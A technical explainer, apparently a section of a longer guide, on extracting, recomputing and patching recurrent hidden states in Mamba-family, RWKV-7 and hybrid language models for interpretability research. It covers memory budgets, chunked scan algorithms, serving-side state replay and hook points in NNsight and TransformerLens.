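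**Projections** store a few combinations of the state's numbers. The layer already computes one projection, C_t h_t, which is available at hook_y and takes 8 MiB per layer. It contains only what the layer reads from the state at that token, so it may omit information the layer stores for later.

Projecting each state with a fixed random matrix is less selective. Reducing a state from 32,768 numbers to 256 this way typically preserves the distance between two states to within about 4 percent. All layers can share one matrix, which takes 32 MiB. The projections are enough to compare states across texts or group similar ones, but a researcher can't use them for patching because the full states can't be recovered from them.

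### Recomputing h from its inputs

Rerunning the scan recovers every state h from x, Δ, B and the fixed matrix A. For 1,024 tokens, x and Δ each take 8 MiB per layer and B takes 64 KiB, so storing them takes about 16 MiB instead of the 128 MiB for h.

The same inputs also give Ā and B̄, so 771 MiB of inputs for the whole model can replace 18 GiB. If the model runs in bfloat16, x and B are already in that format, so storing them in 16 bits loses no precision. With Δ kept in float32, the inputs then take 12 MiB per layer.

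The researcher can store even less by rerunning more of the layer:

| Stored per layer | One layer | 48 layers | What has to run again |
|---|---|---|---|
| h | 128 MiB | 6 GiB | Nothing |
| x, Δ and B | 16 MiB | 771 MiB | The scan |
| x | 8 MiB | 384 MiB | The projections for Δ and B, and the scan |
| Residual stream before the layer | 4 MiB | 192 MiB | The whole layer |

Recomputation works well with HookedMamba's `fast_ssm=True`, which keeps the hook points on the kernel's inputs available. A researcher can save `hook_ssm_input`, `hook_delta_2` and `hook_B` during a fast run, apply softplus to `hook_delta_2`, and recompute states only for the layers that turn out to be interesting.

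The fused kernel can also recompute a single state. Calling `selective_scan_fn` on the first t tokens with `return_last_state=True` returns the state after token t in one kernel launch, without storing the earlier states. The function also requires C, but any tensor of the right shape works because C doesn't affect the state. If Δ already includes the bias and softplus, the call has to omit `delta_bias` and keep `delta_softplus=False`.

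A patching experiment should recompute the states of both runs with the same code. If a hook changed h in layer 10 during the original run, recomputing layer 10 from its inputs gives the unedited states, because that layer's x, Δ and B don't depend on its own h. The recomputed states of later layers are correct because their inputs already include the effects of the edit.

Saving every k-th state shortens the recomputation. With k = 64, the 16 saved states take 2 MiB per layer, and the loop reaches any other state in at most 63 steps instead of up to 1,024. The inputs for the tokens in between still take 16 MiB, so this reduces recomputation time but not memory use. Mamba's own kernel can't continue from a saved state, but a Python loop or the sequential kernel in *mamba triton* can.

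For Mamba-2, the fused code can supply the saved states. Its scan processes the text in chunks, and according to vLLM's *ssd combined*, the option `return_intermediate_states` returns the state for every chunk instead of only the last one. With chunks of 256 tokens, mamba2-370m yields four states per layer for a 1,024-token text, which take 4 MiB instead of the 1 GiB needed for all states. The function also accepts initial states, so it can resume from a saved state.

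Recomputation saves far more memory in Mamba-2 than in Mamba. In the notation of *ReplaySSM*, a 2026 post on the website of Tri Dao, one of Mamba's two authors, the state S of a head changes as follows:

```
S_t = a_t S_(t−1) + Δ_t (v_t k_tᵀ)
```

Here v_t is the head's part of x_t, k_t is B_t, and a_t and Δ_t are single numbers. The product v_t k_tᵀ has 64 × 128 = 8,192 entries, but the two vectors together have only 192, and heads in the same group share k_t. In mamba2-370m, the inputs of one layer are 2,208 numbers per token, compared with 262,144 for the state. For 1,024 tokens and all layers, the inputs take 414 MiB and the states take 48 GiB.

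Mamba-2 also doesn't need a loop to compute a single state. Because a head's whole state decays at one rate, a program can multiply each v by Δ and by the decay accumulated since its token, then multiply the matrix of these vectors by the matrix of k vectors, which GPUs do very quickly.

This method needs a change for layers whose update depends on the previous state. Gated DeltaNet, the recurrent layer in the Qwen3.5 models, reads the state at k_t and writes a correction, u_t = β_t (v_t − S k_t), where S is the decayed previous state. Recomputing the state from v would require computing every earlier state in order. *ReplaySSM* therefore stores u instead of v, so the state is again a weighted sum of products of u and k.

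### Why serving software rebuilds states

Software that generates text for many users has a similar memory problem because of speculative decoding, in which a small draft model proposes several tokens and the main model checks them together. If the main model rejects a token, it has to return to the state before that token. A transformer can ignore the rejected entries in its record, but a recurrent model has already mixed the rejected tokens into its state.

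The most direct solution is to store the state after every token, as a researcher would. FlashInfer's `selective_state_update` can write these states to a buffer of shape batch × steps × heads × channels × state entries, like the buffer in NVIDIA's update kernel. The buffer's size is manageable for a few draft tokens, but for a whole text it is as large as the full state cache.

*ReplaySSM* measures the effect of storing every state in vLLM. With four draft tokens, storing their states cut the number of requests that fit into memory at once to about a quarter. On Qwen3.5-122B with six draft tokens, the kernel took 4.85 times as long as in ordinary generation. Most of the extra time comes from moving states to and from the GPU's main memory. Gu and Dao kept h on the chip to avoid these transfers.

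Other programs save states less often. llama.cpp, a program for running language models on ordinary computers, keeps the last eight saved states per text, according to *Speculative Decoding for PLaMo 2 in llama.cpp*. For the 8-billion-parameter model in that study, each state takes about 33.5 MiB. Saving one for every token of a 1,024-token text would take 33.5 GiB.

*ReplaySSM* keeps one older state and a short buffer of the inputs since then. For most tokens, the kernel computes the output directly from these and never forms the current state. When the buffer is full, the kernel merges the inputs into the older state and starts again. Rejecting a draft token only requires dropping its inputs from the buffer. The post reports speedups of up to 1.48 times for ordinary generation and, compared with vLLM's ordinary generation, 1.87 to 1.96 times for speculative decoding. In 2024, *Snakes and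 Ladders* had already proposed a method called Activation Replay that recomputes states to undo draft tokens.

FlashInfer provides kernels for this scheme. Its documentation of `checkpointing_ssu` lists the buffered inputs as x for every head, B for every group of heads, and Δ after softplus. For a layer with 128 heads, 64 channels per head, 128 state entries per channel, and eight groups, these inputs take 296 KiB for 16 tokens with x and B in bfloat16, while 16 full states would take 64 MiB.

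Under this scheme, the current state often isn't in memory, but a server may still need it, for example to save it for other requests that begin with the same text. According to FlashInfer, the function `replayssm_materialize` builds the state at a selected token from an older state and the buffer. A researcher needs the same operation to inspect one h_t.

The function only works for tokens whose inputs are still in the buffer. The fastest buffer sizes in *ReplaySSM*'s tests were 8 tokens for the Nemotron-3 models, which use Mamba-2, and 16 for Qwen3.5. After the kernel merges the inputs into the saved state, it reuses their space, and the states in between are lost. To study a whole text this way, a researcher has to either copy the buffer before each merge or save the inputs with hooks and recompute the states in PyTorch, which also provides gradients.

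## From mid-2024: Mamba-2, Mamba-3, RWKV and hybrid models

Mamba's fused kernel computes every state and discards nearly all of them, while the algorithm of its successor, Mamba-2, never computes most of them. Dao and Gu (2024), in *Transformers are SSMs*, designed the algorithm around matrix multiplication, which GPUs do much faster than the elementwise updates of a scan. With 64 state entries per channel, they measured it at two to eight times the speed of Mamba's kernel.

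### Chunks instead of a scan

All the channels and state entries in a Mamba-2 head share one decay factor a_t per token, so one number per head describes how strongly token j influences the output at a later token i:

```
M_ij = a_i · a_(i−1) · … · a_(j+1) · (C_i · B_j)
```

C_i · B_j is a sum over the state entries, and B here already includes the factor Δ. The grid of these numbers resembles an attention pattern without the softmax, with C_i as the query and B_j as the key. Computing the grid for a whole text takes time proportional to the square of its length, so Dao and Gu cut the text into chunks and do the following:

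1. Within each chunk, compute M and multiply it by x. This gives the outputs the chunk would have if the text began there.
2. For each chunk, add up the contributions B_j x_j, decayed to the chunk's last token. This gives the chunk's final state, again as if the text began there.
3. Combine these final states across chunks, which gives the true state at the end of every chunk.
4. Decay the true state from the end of the previous chunk to each token, multiply it by C, and add the result to the outputs.

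The table shows a worked example for one channel with two state entries and a chunk of four tokens. The decay factor is 0.5 at every token, and the previous chunk ended with the state (4, 8).

| Token | x | B | C | Output from this chunk | Output from the earlier state | y | True h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | 2 | 6 | 8 | (4, 4) |
| 2 | 4 | (0, 1) | (2, 1) | 6 | 4 | 10 | (2, 6) |
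| 3 | 2 | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | −1.5 | −0.5 | −2 | (3, 5) |
| 4 | 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | 4.25 | 0.75 | 5 | (2.5, 2.5) |

For token 3, the row of M is (0.25, −0.5, 0), so the chunk contributes 0.25 · 2 − 0.5 · 4 = −1.5. The earlier state contributes C_3 · (4, 8) · 0.125 = −0.5. The algorithm gets the correct output, −2, without forming (3, 5), and it never forms (4, 4) or (2, 6) either. It computes only the last state, by adding (2.25, 2) from this chunk to 0.0625 · (4, 8) from the previous one.

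Hidden states are harder to extract from Mamba-2 than from Mamba, because an edited Mamba kernel can write out each h_t, while Mamba-2's kernels don't compute h_t between chunk ends.

The chunk-end states are fairly easy to get. The code divides the work among five GPU kernels, and a PyTorch blog post describes what some of them compute, including each chunk's state in isolation and then its true state. The kernels pass these results through main memory, so a researcher can read them by wrapping the Python functions that launch the kernels. The post proposes fusing all five kernels to avoid this memory traffic, but that would hide the intermediate results. The code can also return the chunk-end states directly. NVIDIA's *core.ssm.ops.ssd_combined* lets the caller choose the chunks and accepts cumulative chunk lengths, so a caller can apparently end a chunk at the token of interest.

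Changing a chunk-end state between two kernels affects the next chunk's outputs but no later state, because the code has already combined the states across chunks by then.

### Recovering a state at any token

Dao and Gu's paper includes a plain PyTorch function, `ssd`, that performs the four steps in about 30 lines. The Mamba package contains a version of it in `ssd_minimal.py`. Unlike the plain loop for Mamba, it launches a small, fixed number of GPU operations however long the text is, and Dao and Gu call it relatively efficient without special kernels. By default it uses chunks of 64 tokens and returns the outputs and the final state.

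Setting the chunk length to 1 makes every token the end of a chunk. The local variable `new_states` then holds the initial state followed by every h_t, so adding `new_states[:, 1:]` to the return values exposes every h_t. To combine states across chunks, the function multiplies a square matrix of decay factors by all the chunk states. With one token per chunk, the matrix for a 1,024-token text has 1,025 rows and columns. In mamba2-370m, this step takes about 275 billion multiplications per layer, roughly a thousand times as many as decaying the state token by token. The function also holds at least 2 GiB of states in memory while it runs.

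A Python loop needs far less arithmetic but launches more operations:

| Text length | Chunk length 1, 48 layers | Python loop, 48 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 256 tokens | 0.2 seconds | 0.5 seconds |
| 1,024 tokens | 2.6 seconds | 2 seconds |
| 4,096 tokens | 42 seconds | 8 seconds |

These estimates assume a GPU that sustains 10 trillion operations per second, and four launches of 10 microseconds each per loop step. Based on them, chunk length 1 seems better for short prompts and a loop for longer texts, especially since memory for the states also becomes a problem.

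Neither version of `new_states` is suitable for patching, since a change to one row affects only the following token's output. But `ssd` accepts an initial state, so a researcher can split the text instead:

```
y1, h = ssd(x[:, :t], A[:, :t], B[:, :t], C[:, :t], block_len=t)
h = edit(h)
y2, _ = ssd(x[:, t:], A[:, t:], B[:, t:], C[:, t:],
            block_len=L-t, initial_states=h[:, None])
```

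Each part is a single chunk, which avoids the function's requirement that the length be a multiple of the chunk length. The edit affects every token after t but not y_t, which the first call has already computed. HookedMamba applies its patches before computing y_t, so the same experiment can give different results in the two setups. PyTorch records both calls, and the gradient with respect to the edited h covers all later outputs.

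Other programmers have gone back to computing every state. Modular's *mamba2_ssd_scan* documents a kernel that runs the recurrence token by token and matches the semantics of the chunked kernel. A personal blog post, *mamba 2 triton*, describes a Triton kernel that keeps h for a whole block of tokens in the GPU's registers. In the post's benchmark at 2,048 tokens, a forward and backward pass took about a quarter as long as with the official kernels. If others can reproduce that, computing every state doesn't have to be slow, although writing them all to main memory would still take time.

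### One projection for every coefficient

The code of EasyDeL, a JAX library with its own Mamba-2 layer, shows how the sizes add up in Mamba-2's combined input projection. For mamba2-370m, `in_proj` maps 1,024 numbers to 4,384:

| Columns of the output | Value |
|---|---|
| 0 to 2047 | Gate z |
| 2048 to 4095 | x, 64 numbers for each of 32 heads |
| 4096 to 4223 | B |
| 4224 to 4351 | C |
| 4352 to 4383 | Δ before softplus, one number per head |

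Module hooks alone therefore can't provide a separate hook for each value. A hook on `in_proj` receives all five, so a researcher who wants to change only one has to copy the output, overwrite the right columns and return the copy. Hook points for single values need code that splits the tensor, as in TransformerLens' Mamba-2 support.

B and C also pass through the convolution before they reach the scan. Dao and Gu's equations apply the convolution only to x, but EasyDeL convolves x, B and C together, in 2,304 channels. So the B columns in the output of `in_proj` aren't the B_t of the recurrence. Changing them at token t changes the recurrence's B at tokens t through t+3. To change B at only one token, the researcher has to edit the convolution's output after SiLU.

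Mamba-2's parallel design makes some experiments cleaner. In Mamba, patching x also changes Δ, B and C, because the layer computes them from x. In Mamba-2, a researcher can patch x without changing these coefficients. Setting a head's 64 columns of x to zero stops only that head from writing to its state. Zeroing B can't isolate a head this way, because all heads in a group share B, and mamba2-370m has only one group.

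Mamba-2 also normalizes the gated result just before `out_proj`. Removing one head's output changes how the normalization scales the others, so the heads' contributions to the layer's update are not additive.

The same script can again run different code on different machines, depending on the GPU and the installed packages. *modeling mamba2*, a Mamba-2 file for Hugging Face's library, imports the Triton kernels only if the machine has an NVIDIA GPU and version 2.0.4 or later of mamba_ssm.

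### Mamba-2 without custom kernels

The chunked algorithm consists mostly of matrix products, so a general-purpose compiler can handle it. *Compiler-First State Space Duality and Portable O(1) Autoregressive Caching for Inference* (Santoni, 2026) implements Mamba-2 in JAX, a Python library for array computing, without hand-written GPU code. The forward function for the recurrence has fewer than 60 lines. JAX passes it to the XLA compiler, which merges elementwise operations and maps the matrix products onto the hardware. The same source runs on CPUs, NVIDIA GPUs and Google's TPUs.

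On a TPU v6e, the 2.7-billion-parameter model reached about 140 trillion operations per second while processing a prompt, or 15 percent of the chip's peak. During generation it used up to 64 percent of the memory bandwidth. Santoni compared speed with the same code without a cache, not with the official Triton kernels, so the figures don't show how much speed one loses by avoiding custom kernels.

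The 130-million-parameter model generated the same 64 tokens as the official code, and its scores on a 512-token input agreed to within about 0.0002. Computing the decay factors in bfloat16 instead of float32 raised the largest error in the scores to 0.013, enough to matter in a patching experiment with small effects.

In array code, the chunk-end states are named variables in a short Python function, so a small edit can return them. The states within a chunk are still missing because the algorithm, rather than the kernel, omits them. Santoni's prefill keeps only the last chunk's state.

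Generation updates the state after every token, but inside a loop that XLA compiles as a whole. No Python code runs between tokens, so an ordinary hook function can't run there either. A researcher can run the loop in Python instead and read or replace the state between steps. The slowdown depends on the size of the model:

| Model | Compiled loop, tokens per second | Python loop, tokens per second |
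|---|---|---|
| 130M | 1,588 | 662 |
| 370M | 643 | 392 |
| 780M | 327 | 325 |
| 2.7B | 96 | 97 |

Access to every state during generation barely slows models with 780 million parameters or more. These are TPU figures for 128 generated tokens, and they don't include the time needed to copy the states elsewhere.

Editing a compiled function also requires recompiling it, which took Santoni between 2.5 and 43 seconds depending on the model and the text length. An edit can slow the code by preventing the compiler from merging operations. When Santoni replaced a fixed mask with a loop that applied the mask row by row, prefill fell from 42,631 to 7,330 tokens per second with bitwise identical output.

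### What Mamba-3 adds to the recurrence

Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mamba-3*, changed the recurrence in three ways, each of which affects how to interpret a state. They also derived the short formula B̄ = ΔB used in Mamba's released code, which until then had been a heuristic, and called it the exponential-Euler rule.

**An extra input term.** Mamba-3 also adds the previous token's input to the state:

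```
h_t = α_t h_(t−1) + β_t B_(t−1) x_(t−1) + γ_t B_t x_t

α_t = exp(Δ_t A_t)
β_t = (1 − λ_t) Δ_t α_t
γ_t = λ_t Δ_t
```

The model computes λ_t, a number between 0 and 1, from the text. When λ_t = 1, the middle term disappears and the recurrence is the same as Mamba-2's. When A = −1, Δ = 0.1 and λ_t = 0.5, the weights on the three terms are 0.905, 0.045 and 0.05. Lahoti and colleagues report that the new term, together with learned biases on B and C, can replace the short convolution.

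With the extra term, the recurrence carries both h_t and B_t x_t forward to the next token, so a researcher who patches in a state from a different text has to swap both.

According to *burn_mamba/mamba3/single_ssd/mod.rs*, part of a Rust version of Mamba-3, the official kernels fold the extra term into the state. They weight B_t x_t by γ_t + (1 − λ_(t+1)) Δ_(t+1) instead of γ_t, so a state in the middle of a text depends on the *next* token. If B_t x_t is 3 for some entry, and the next token has λ = 0.5 and Δ = 0.1, the kernel's state is 0.15 higher than h_t. A probe trained on such states could pick up information about a token the model hasn't reached yet. Subtracting the additional term gives the true h_t. At the end of the text, the kernel's state already equals h_t.

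**Rotations.** Mamba-3's state consists of complex numbers, which the model rotates at each token by angles that depend on the text. The rotations let it track, for example, whether the number of ones so far is odd or even, which Mamba-2 can't represent because it shrinks its state without rotating it. The code rotates B and C by the total angle since the start of the text instead of rotating the state, which gives the same outputs.

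The stored state's frame of reference therefore differs from text to text. For example, if the true value of a pair of entries is (1, 0) and the angles so far add up to 90 degrees, the code stores (0, −1). If a researcher copies this into a run whose angles add up to zero, the model reads it as (0, −1) instead of (1, 0). Before patching, the researcher has to undo the source run's rotation and apply the target run's.

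The MIMO (multi-input, multi-output) version of Mamba-3 writes several input vectors to the state at each token and reads several outputs. The state stays the same size, but B_t and C_t become matrices with one column per input or output. For a rank of 4, Lahoti and colleagues divide the chunk length by 4 to limit training overhead, and report that the kernel takes twice as long to run as the single-input one.

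Shorter chunks give the researcher more true chunk-end states. The single-input *Mamba-3 SISO 187M* from state-spaces has chunks of 64 tokens, and the group's rank-4 *Mamba-3 MIMO 895M* has chunks of 16. Over the full context of 2,048 tokens, the code forms 32 states per layer for the smaller model and 128 for the larger one. The example in Gu and Dao's README halves the chunk length when the model doesn't run in bfloat16, so changing the number format can also change which tokens have a state.

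The official Mamba-3 layer is in `mamba3.py`. An unofficial package, also named *Mamba-3* and installed as mamba3-ssm, implements the model in plain PyTorch for readability, without Triton or CUDA kernels. Anyone who uses it to study a released model should first compare its outputs with those of the official code.

It is unclear whether the Mamba repository still builds the original CUDA scan by default. A 2026 version of Gu and Dao's README covers all three generations of Mamba, lists CUDA 11.6 or later as a requirement, and mentions no option for including or leaving out the scan, though later versions may differ. Running `import selective_scan_cuda` after `import torch` shows whether a particular installation has the compiled scan, since Python raises an error if it is missing. The README's instructions for Mamba-3 are to build the package from source with `MAMBA_FORCE_BUILD=TRUE`. Anyone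 who has done this has the tools to compile an edited scan.

### RWKV's states

In RWKV-7, the state consists of more than the square matrix per head. The pseudocode in *RWKV-7 "Goose" with Expressive Dynamic State Evolution* (2025) shows three stored values per layer:

- `timemix_wkvstate`, the matrices of the recurrence, which RWKV calls time-mixing
- `timemix_shiftstate`, the last token's input to the time-mixing block
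- `chanmix_shiftstate`, the last token's input to the feed-forward block

Time-mixing blends each token's input with the previous one before it computes the key, value, decay and other coefficients. The two shift states therefore serve a similar purpose to Mamba's stored convolution inputs, and a researcher who replaces only the matrices leaves behind some information from the original text.

Reading the states requires no hooks, because the model function takes the state as an argument and returns the updated state with the logits. A researcher can feed in one token per call and copy or edit the state between calls, as with Mamba's `step`. Processing 1,024 tokens this way with the 24-layer RWKV-7 1.5B takes 24,576 sequential layer updates.

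RWKV's developers also distribute a CUDA kernel for the recurrence. Their `rwkv` Python package compiles it only if the user sets the environment variable `RWKV_CUDA_ON` to 1. As with Mamba's kernel, patching partway through a text requires single-token calls or a plain PyTorch loop.

In RWKV-7, the first layer returns its value vectors and every later layer blends them into its own, so information passes between layers outside the residual stream. In HookedMamba, a researcher can restart the model at a middle layer from a cached residual stream alone, but RWKV-7 also needs the first layer's values. Patching those values affects all later layers directly, even if the researcher restores the residual stream after the first layer.

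### Two kinds of layers in one model

Many newer models combine recurrent layers with a few attention layers. Dao and Gu tested this on a 48-layer model with 350 million parameters. Perplexity (lower is better) was 8.60 with only Mamba-2 layers and 8.68 for a transformer. It fell to 8.26 when they replaced six of the Mamba-2 layers with attention. They suggest that the attention layers retrieve earlier tokens that the recurrent layers would otherwise have to compress. Their larger hybrid, mamba2attn-2.7b, has 58 Mamba-2 layers and 6 attention layers.

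IBM's Granite 4.0 has a similar ratio. The version in the *Granite 4.0 Mamba-2 Interpretability Tool*, a public web page, has 28 Mamba-2 layers and 4 transformer layers. The tool displays the attention patterns of the transformer layers and reconstructs "hidden attention" patterns for the Mamba-2 layers with a formula from Ali and colleagues.

For Mamba-2, such a pattern is the grid M, computed over the whole text instead of within chunks. Each head has one grid, shared by its 64 channels, so a layer the size of mamba2-370m's has 32 grids. For 1,024 tokens, the grids take 128 MiB in float32, compared with 1 GiB for the layer's states. Their memory grows with the square of the text's length, and beyond 8,192 tokens they take more than the states.

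Entries in a Mamba-2 layer's grid can't be compared with attention weights by size alone. Attention weights are positive and add up to one, while the row for token 3 in the example above was (0.25, −0.5, 0). The Mamba-2 grid also omits the gate and the convolution, which has already mixed neighbouring tokens.

With either pattern, a researcher can cut the link between two tokens. Masking one entry before the softmax in an attention layer raises the other weights in the row, whereas subtracting M_ij x_j from the output of a Mamba-2 layer leaves the other contributions unchanged. In the example, removing token 2's contribution to token 3 changes the output from −2 to −2 − (−0.5 · 4) = 0. The state still carries token 2 to all later tokens.

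Erasing earlier context takes more steps in a hybrid than in a pure Mamba model. In the pure model, a researcher can zero every layer's state and stored convolution inputs after token t, and no information from earlier tokens reaches the rest of the text. In Granite, the four attention layers also hold keys and values for every earlier token. The researcher has to mask those too, or the model can still retrieve the erased information. If patching only the recurrent states has a small effect, the information may therefore have passed through the attention layers.

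Fast attention kernels return the output without the attention pattern, and the Mamba-2 kernels return it without most states. To get both patterns and states from a hybrid, a researcher has to switch the attention layers to a slower version that computes the pattern explicitly and run the Mamba-2 layers with a recurrence or a chunk length of 1. The 28 recurrent layers will usually take most of the compute, so it makes sense to find the important layers with ordinary residual-stream patches before instrumenting their states.

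## General wrappers: nnsight and the TransformerLens bridge, 2024 to 2026

HookedMamba exposes every state h, but only for Mamba-1. Wrappers leave the existing model code in place and add a uniform way to read and change the values that pass between its modules, so they cover other architectures without a new port for each. The two main wrappers, NNsight and version 3 of TransformerLens, can load a Hugging Face Mamba in one line. Neither has a hook point for h, but researchers can recover h from the values the wrappers expose, and can also patch it.

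### How NNsight runs an intervention

Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, introduced NNsight as a Python library that works with any PyTorch model. It wraps every module, including those inside other modules, in an object with the properties `.input` and `.output`. The user writes interventions inside a `with` block, called the tracing context. In the syntax of version 0.8.4, which NNsight's developers published in November 2026, this looks as follows for mamba-370m:

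```
from nnsight import TransformersModel
model = TransformersModel("state-spaces/mamba-370m-hf", dispatch=True)

with model.trace("Shelby gave an apple to"):
    update = model.backbone.layers[10].mixer.output.save()
    model.backbone.layers[20].mixer.output[:] = 0
    logits = model.output.logits.save()
```

The code records the eleventh layer's update, sets the twenty-first layer's update to zero and keeps the model's scores. NNsight discards anything the user doesn't mark with `.save()`.

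NNsight defers the code in the block until the model runs. In the 2024 design, it recorded the operations applied to placeholders, assembled them into an intervention graph, and ran the graph alongside the model when the block ended. According to NNsight's guide from April 2026, the library now copies the code out of the block and runs it in a separate thread. When this code requests a module's output, the thread waits until the model has computed it. The model then pauses until the thread requests another value or finishes, so the intervention code works on real tensors.

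Because of this design, the code must access values in the order the model computes them. In a Mamba layer, `in_proj` comes before `x_proj`, which comes before `out_proj`. Accessing an earlier value after a later one causes a deadlock or an error.

NNsight can also run several prompts in one batch and move values between them. In Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues' example, one prompt ends "The Colosseum is located in the city of" and the other is about the Louvre. Copying the vector for "Colosseum" from the output of an early layer into the Louvre run changes the answer from Paris to Rome. The same code works for the residual stream of a Mamba model, but prompts of equal length are safer because padding tokens may affect the recurrent state.

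The method `model.scan()` passes fake tensors, which have shapes but no values, through the model so that users can check an intervention before they run it. It is unrelated to the selective scan.

Deferring the intervention code seems to add little running time. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compared NNsight with other PyTorch intervention libraries on three transformers, from GPT-2 to the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, and found similar running times. They didn't time a recurrent model, where running time should depend far more on whether the model uses a fused kernel or a Python loop than on the choice of library.

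### What NNsight reaches in a Mamba layer

NNsight attaches to modules, so its `.input` and `.output` have the same limits as PyTorch hooks. In evaluation mode, they reach the whole layer and its `in_proj`, `x_proj` and `out_proj` on Hugging Face's fast path. On the slow path, they also reach `conv1d` and `dt_proj`. They don't reach the state h on either path.

If code requests the output of `dt_proj` on the fast path, where that module never runs, NNsight's thread waits for a value that never arrives. This should end in an error or a warning, whereas an ordinary hook would give no sign that the value is missing.

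It is unclear whether early versions of NNsight included a Mamba class with a readable scan. NNsight's *Changelog* (2024) for version 0.3.0 mentions neither such a class nor its removal. Version 0.8.4 has wrappers for Hugging Face models, image-generating diffusion models and vLLM, but no Mamba class. A script that imports a Mamba class from NNsight will probably need the exact version it was written for.

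The current version also lets users reach values inside the layer through `.source`. When a user accesses a module's `.source`, NNsight rewrites the module's forward function to intercept the function and method calls inside. Printing `.source` lists these calls by name, and each has an `.input` and an `.output`, as a module does. The user can also list the calls inside a called function.

On the fast path, this reaches the call to `selective_scan_fn`, whose arguments include x, Δ before the bias, A, B and C. The researcher can read or change them before the kernel starts. The recurrence itself runs in compiled code, so it contains no Python calls to intercept.

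On the slow path, the route probably does lead to h. Hugging Face's loop updates `ssm_state` using only the operators * and +, so that line contains no call. The next line multiplies the state by C by calling `torch.matmul` with h_t as the first argument. Overwriting this tensor in place before the multiplication should change both y_t and the later states, since the loop reads the same tensor at the next token. Replacing the argument with a new tensor would change only y_t, because the loop's variable would still hold the old state.

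This call is difficult to trace because it runs once per token. NNsight can step through repeated calls during text generation, with `tracer.iter` or `.next()`, but its guide has no example of a call that repeats inside a single forward function. The most likely mistake is to record h after the first token and treat it as covering the whole sequence. Comparing a few recorded states with states recomputed from x, Δ and B would show whether a given version records them correctly.

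During token-by-token processing, there is a simpler way to read the state h. Hugging Face's model passes its cache, which holds h, to each layer as an argument. NNsight's `.inputs` returns all of a module's arguments, so a researcher can read or change any layer's state before each new token. As with the official single-token kernel, the researcher has to clone the state before saving it.

### Patching h from outside the scan

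A researcher can patch h without reaching into the recurrence at all. Within a layer, x, Δ, B, C and the gate all come from the layer's input and don't depend on h. If h_t changes by δ, the layer's output before the gate therefore changes at each token i from t onwards by exactly

```
C_i · (exp(A · (Δ_(t+1) + … + Δ_i)) · δ)
```

For i = t, the sum in the exponent is empty, and the change is C_t · δ. Multiplying the change by SiLU(z_i) gives the change in the input of `out_proj`, a module input that both wrappers can edit.

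For example, take one channel with two state entries, A = (−1, −2), and a change δ = (1, 0.5). At the next token, Δ is 0.1 and C is (0.5, 1). The change has decayed to (0.905, 0.409), so the output rises by 0.5 · 0.905 + 0.409 = 0.86. With a gate of 2, the researcher adds 1.72 to this channel at the input of `out_proj`. In NNsight, the intervention is short:

```
with model.trace(text):
    mixer = model.backbone.layers[10].mixer
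    gate = silu(mixer.in_proj.output[..., 2048:])
    coeffs = mixer.x_proj.output            # numbers for Δ, then B and C
    extra = change_in_y(coeffs, delta_h, t)
    mixer.out_proj.input[:, t:] += (gate * extra)[:, t:]
```

The researcher has to write `change_in_y`, which computes Δ from the first 64 numbers using the weights and bias of `dt_proj` and then applies the formula above. To choose δ, they also need the original h_t, which the fused kernel returns when run on only the first t tokens.

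This method gives the same result as replacing h_t in a loop, apart from rounding, and still uses the fast kernel. Later layers process the changed residual stream as usual. If the model then generates text, the decayed change must also be added to the layer's cached state, because the correction changes only the output.

Mamba-2 normalizes the gated result before `out_proj`, so the correction belongs instead at the first input of that normalization, which receives y before gating. The sum over Δ also takes less computation because each head has a single decay rate.

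### Running the same code on NDIF

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) runs NNsight code on models it hosts. Adding `remote=True` to `model.trace` sends the interventions to NDIF's servers, and the saved values come back when the job finishes. The local copy of the model loads no weights, so the researcher needs no GPU. According to NNsight's guide, a session can bundle several traces into one request, which waits in the queue only once.

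NDIF hosts a fixed list of models, so a Mamba model is available only if someone has added it. `nnsight.ndif_status()` shows the current list. The server's GPU and installed packages determine which of Hugging Face's code paths runs, so a trace that reaches `dt_proj` on a laptop, where the slow path runs, may fail on the server.

One layer of Mamba-Codestral-7B produces 4 GiB of states for 1,024 tokens, which take nearly six minutes to download at 100 megabits per second. It is faster to recompute the states inside the trace, where NNsight accepts ordinary PyTorch code, and save only a summary such as a probe's output.

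### TransformerLens 3.0 keeps Hugging Face's model

TransformerLens changed how it adds models with version 3.0 in April 2026. Before that, contributors had to translate every new architecture into the library's own transformer code. Larson (2026) calls adding models the biggest pain point of the earlier versions in *TransformerLens 3.0*. Each translation took a lot of work, and any difference from Hugging Face's version could introduce a bug. The library fell behind the field, and requests for missing models piled up.

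Jonah Larson, who took over as primary maintainer in February 2026, announced a replacement called TransformerBridge. It loads the Hugging Face model and runs that model's code. An architecture adapter identifies which of the model's modules are the embedding, the normalizations, the blocks and so on, and the bridge puts a hook point before and after each. Researchers use the same methods as before, such as `run_with_cache`. The release covered 48 architectures and about 9,000 models, compared with roughly two dozen model families at the time of version 2.0.

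The bridge also leaves the weights as Hugging Face stores them. The older HookedTransformer rescaled and centred them by default, but the bridge does so only if the user calls `enable_compatibility_mode()`.

Larson lists two Mamba architectures and several hybrids among the supported models but describes this support as "rough, proof-of-concept implementations". He names fuller support as a goal for the following year. He also expects frequent 3.x releases to fix bugs, but no announcement of a later 3.x version appears to mention a change in how the bridge treats recurrent layers.

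### The bridge's hooks on Mamba and Mamba-2

TransformerLens uses the same components for the blocks and convolutions of Mamba-1 and Mamba-2, but a separate component for each generation's recurrent layer, which Hugging Face calls the mixer. The table shows where values cross a module boundary in mamba-370m and mamba2-370m for a text of L tokens. The first dimension of every tensor is the batch.

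| Value | Mamba-1 | Mamba-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Normalized input of the layer | L × 1024 | L × 1024 |
| Output of `in_proj` | L × 4096: recurrence half and gate | L × 4384: gate, x, B, C and Δ |
| Input of `conv1d` | 2048 × L | 2304 × L |
| Output of `conv1d` | 2048 × (L + 3) | 2304 × (L + 3) |
| Output of `x_proj` | L × 96 | No such module |
| Output of `dt_proj` | L × 2048 | No such module |
| Output of the inner normalization | No such module | L × 2048 |
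| The layer's update | L × 1024 | L × 1024 |
| h_t | None | None |

For Mamba-2, TransformerLens provides four short names: `hook_in_proj`, `hook_conv`, `hook_inner_norm` and `hook_ssm_out`. The Mamba-1 adapter's documentation doesn't list names, so the first column shows Hugging Face's module boundaries. Printing the keys of a cache from `run_with_cache` shows which of them the installed version covers.

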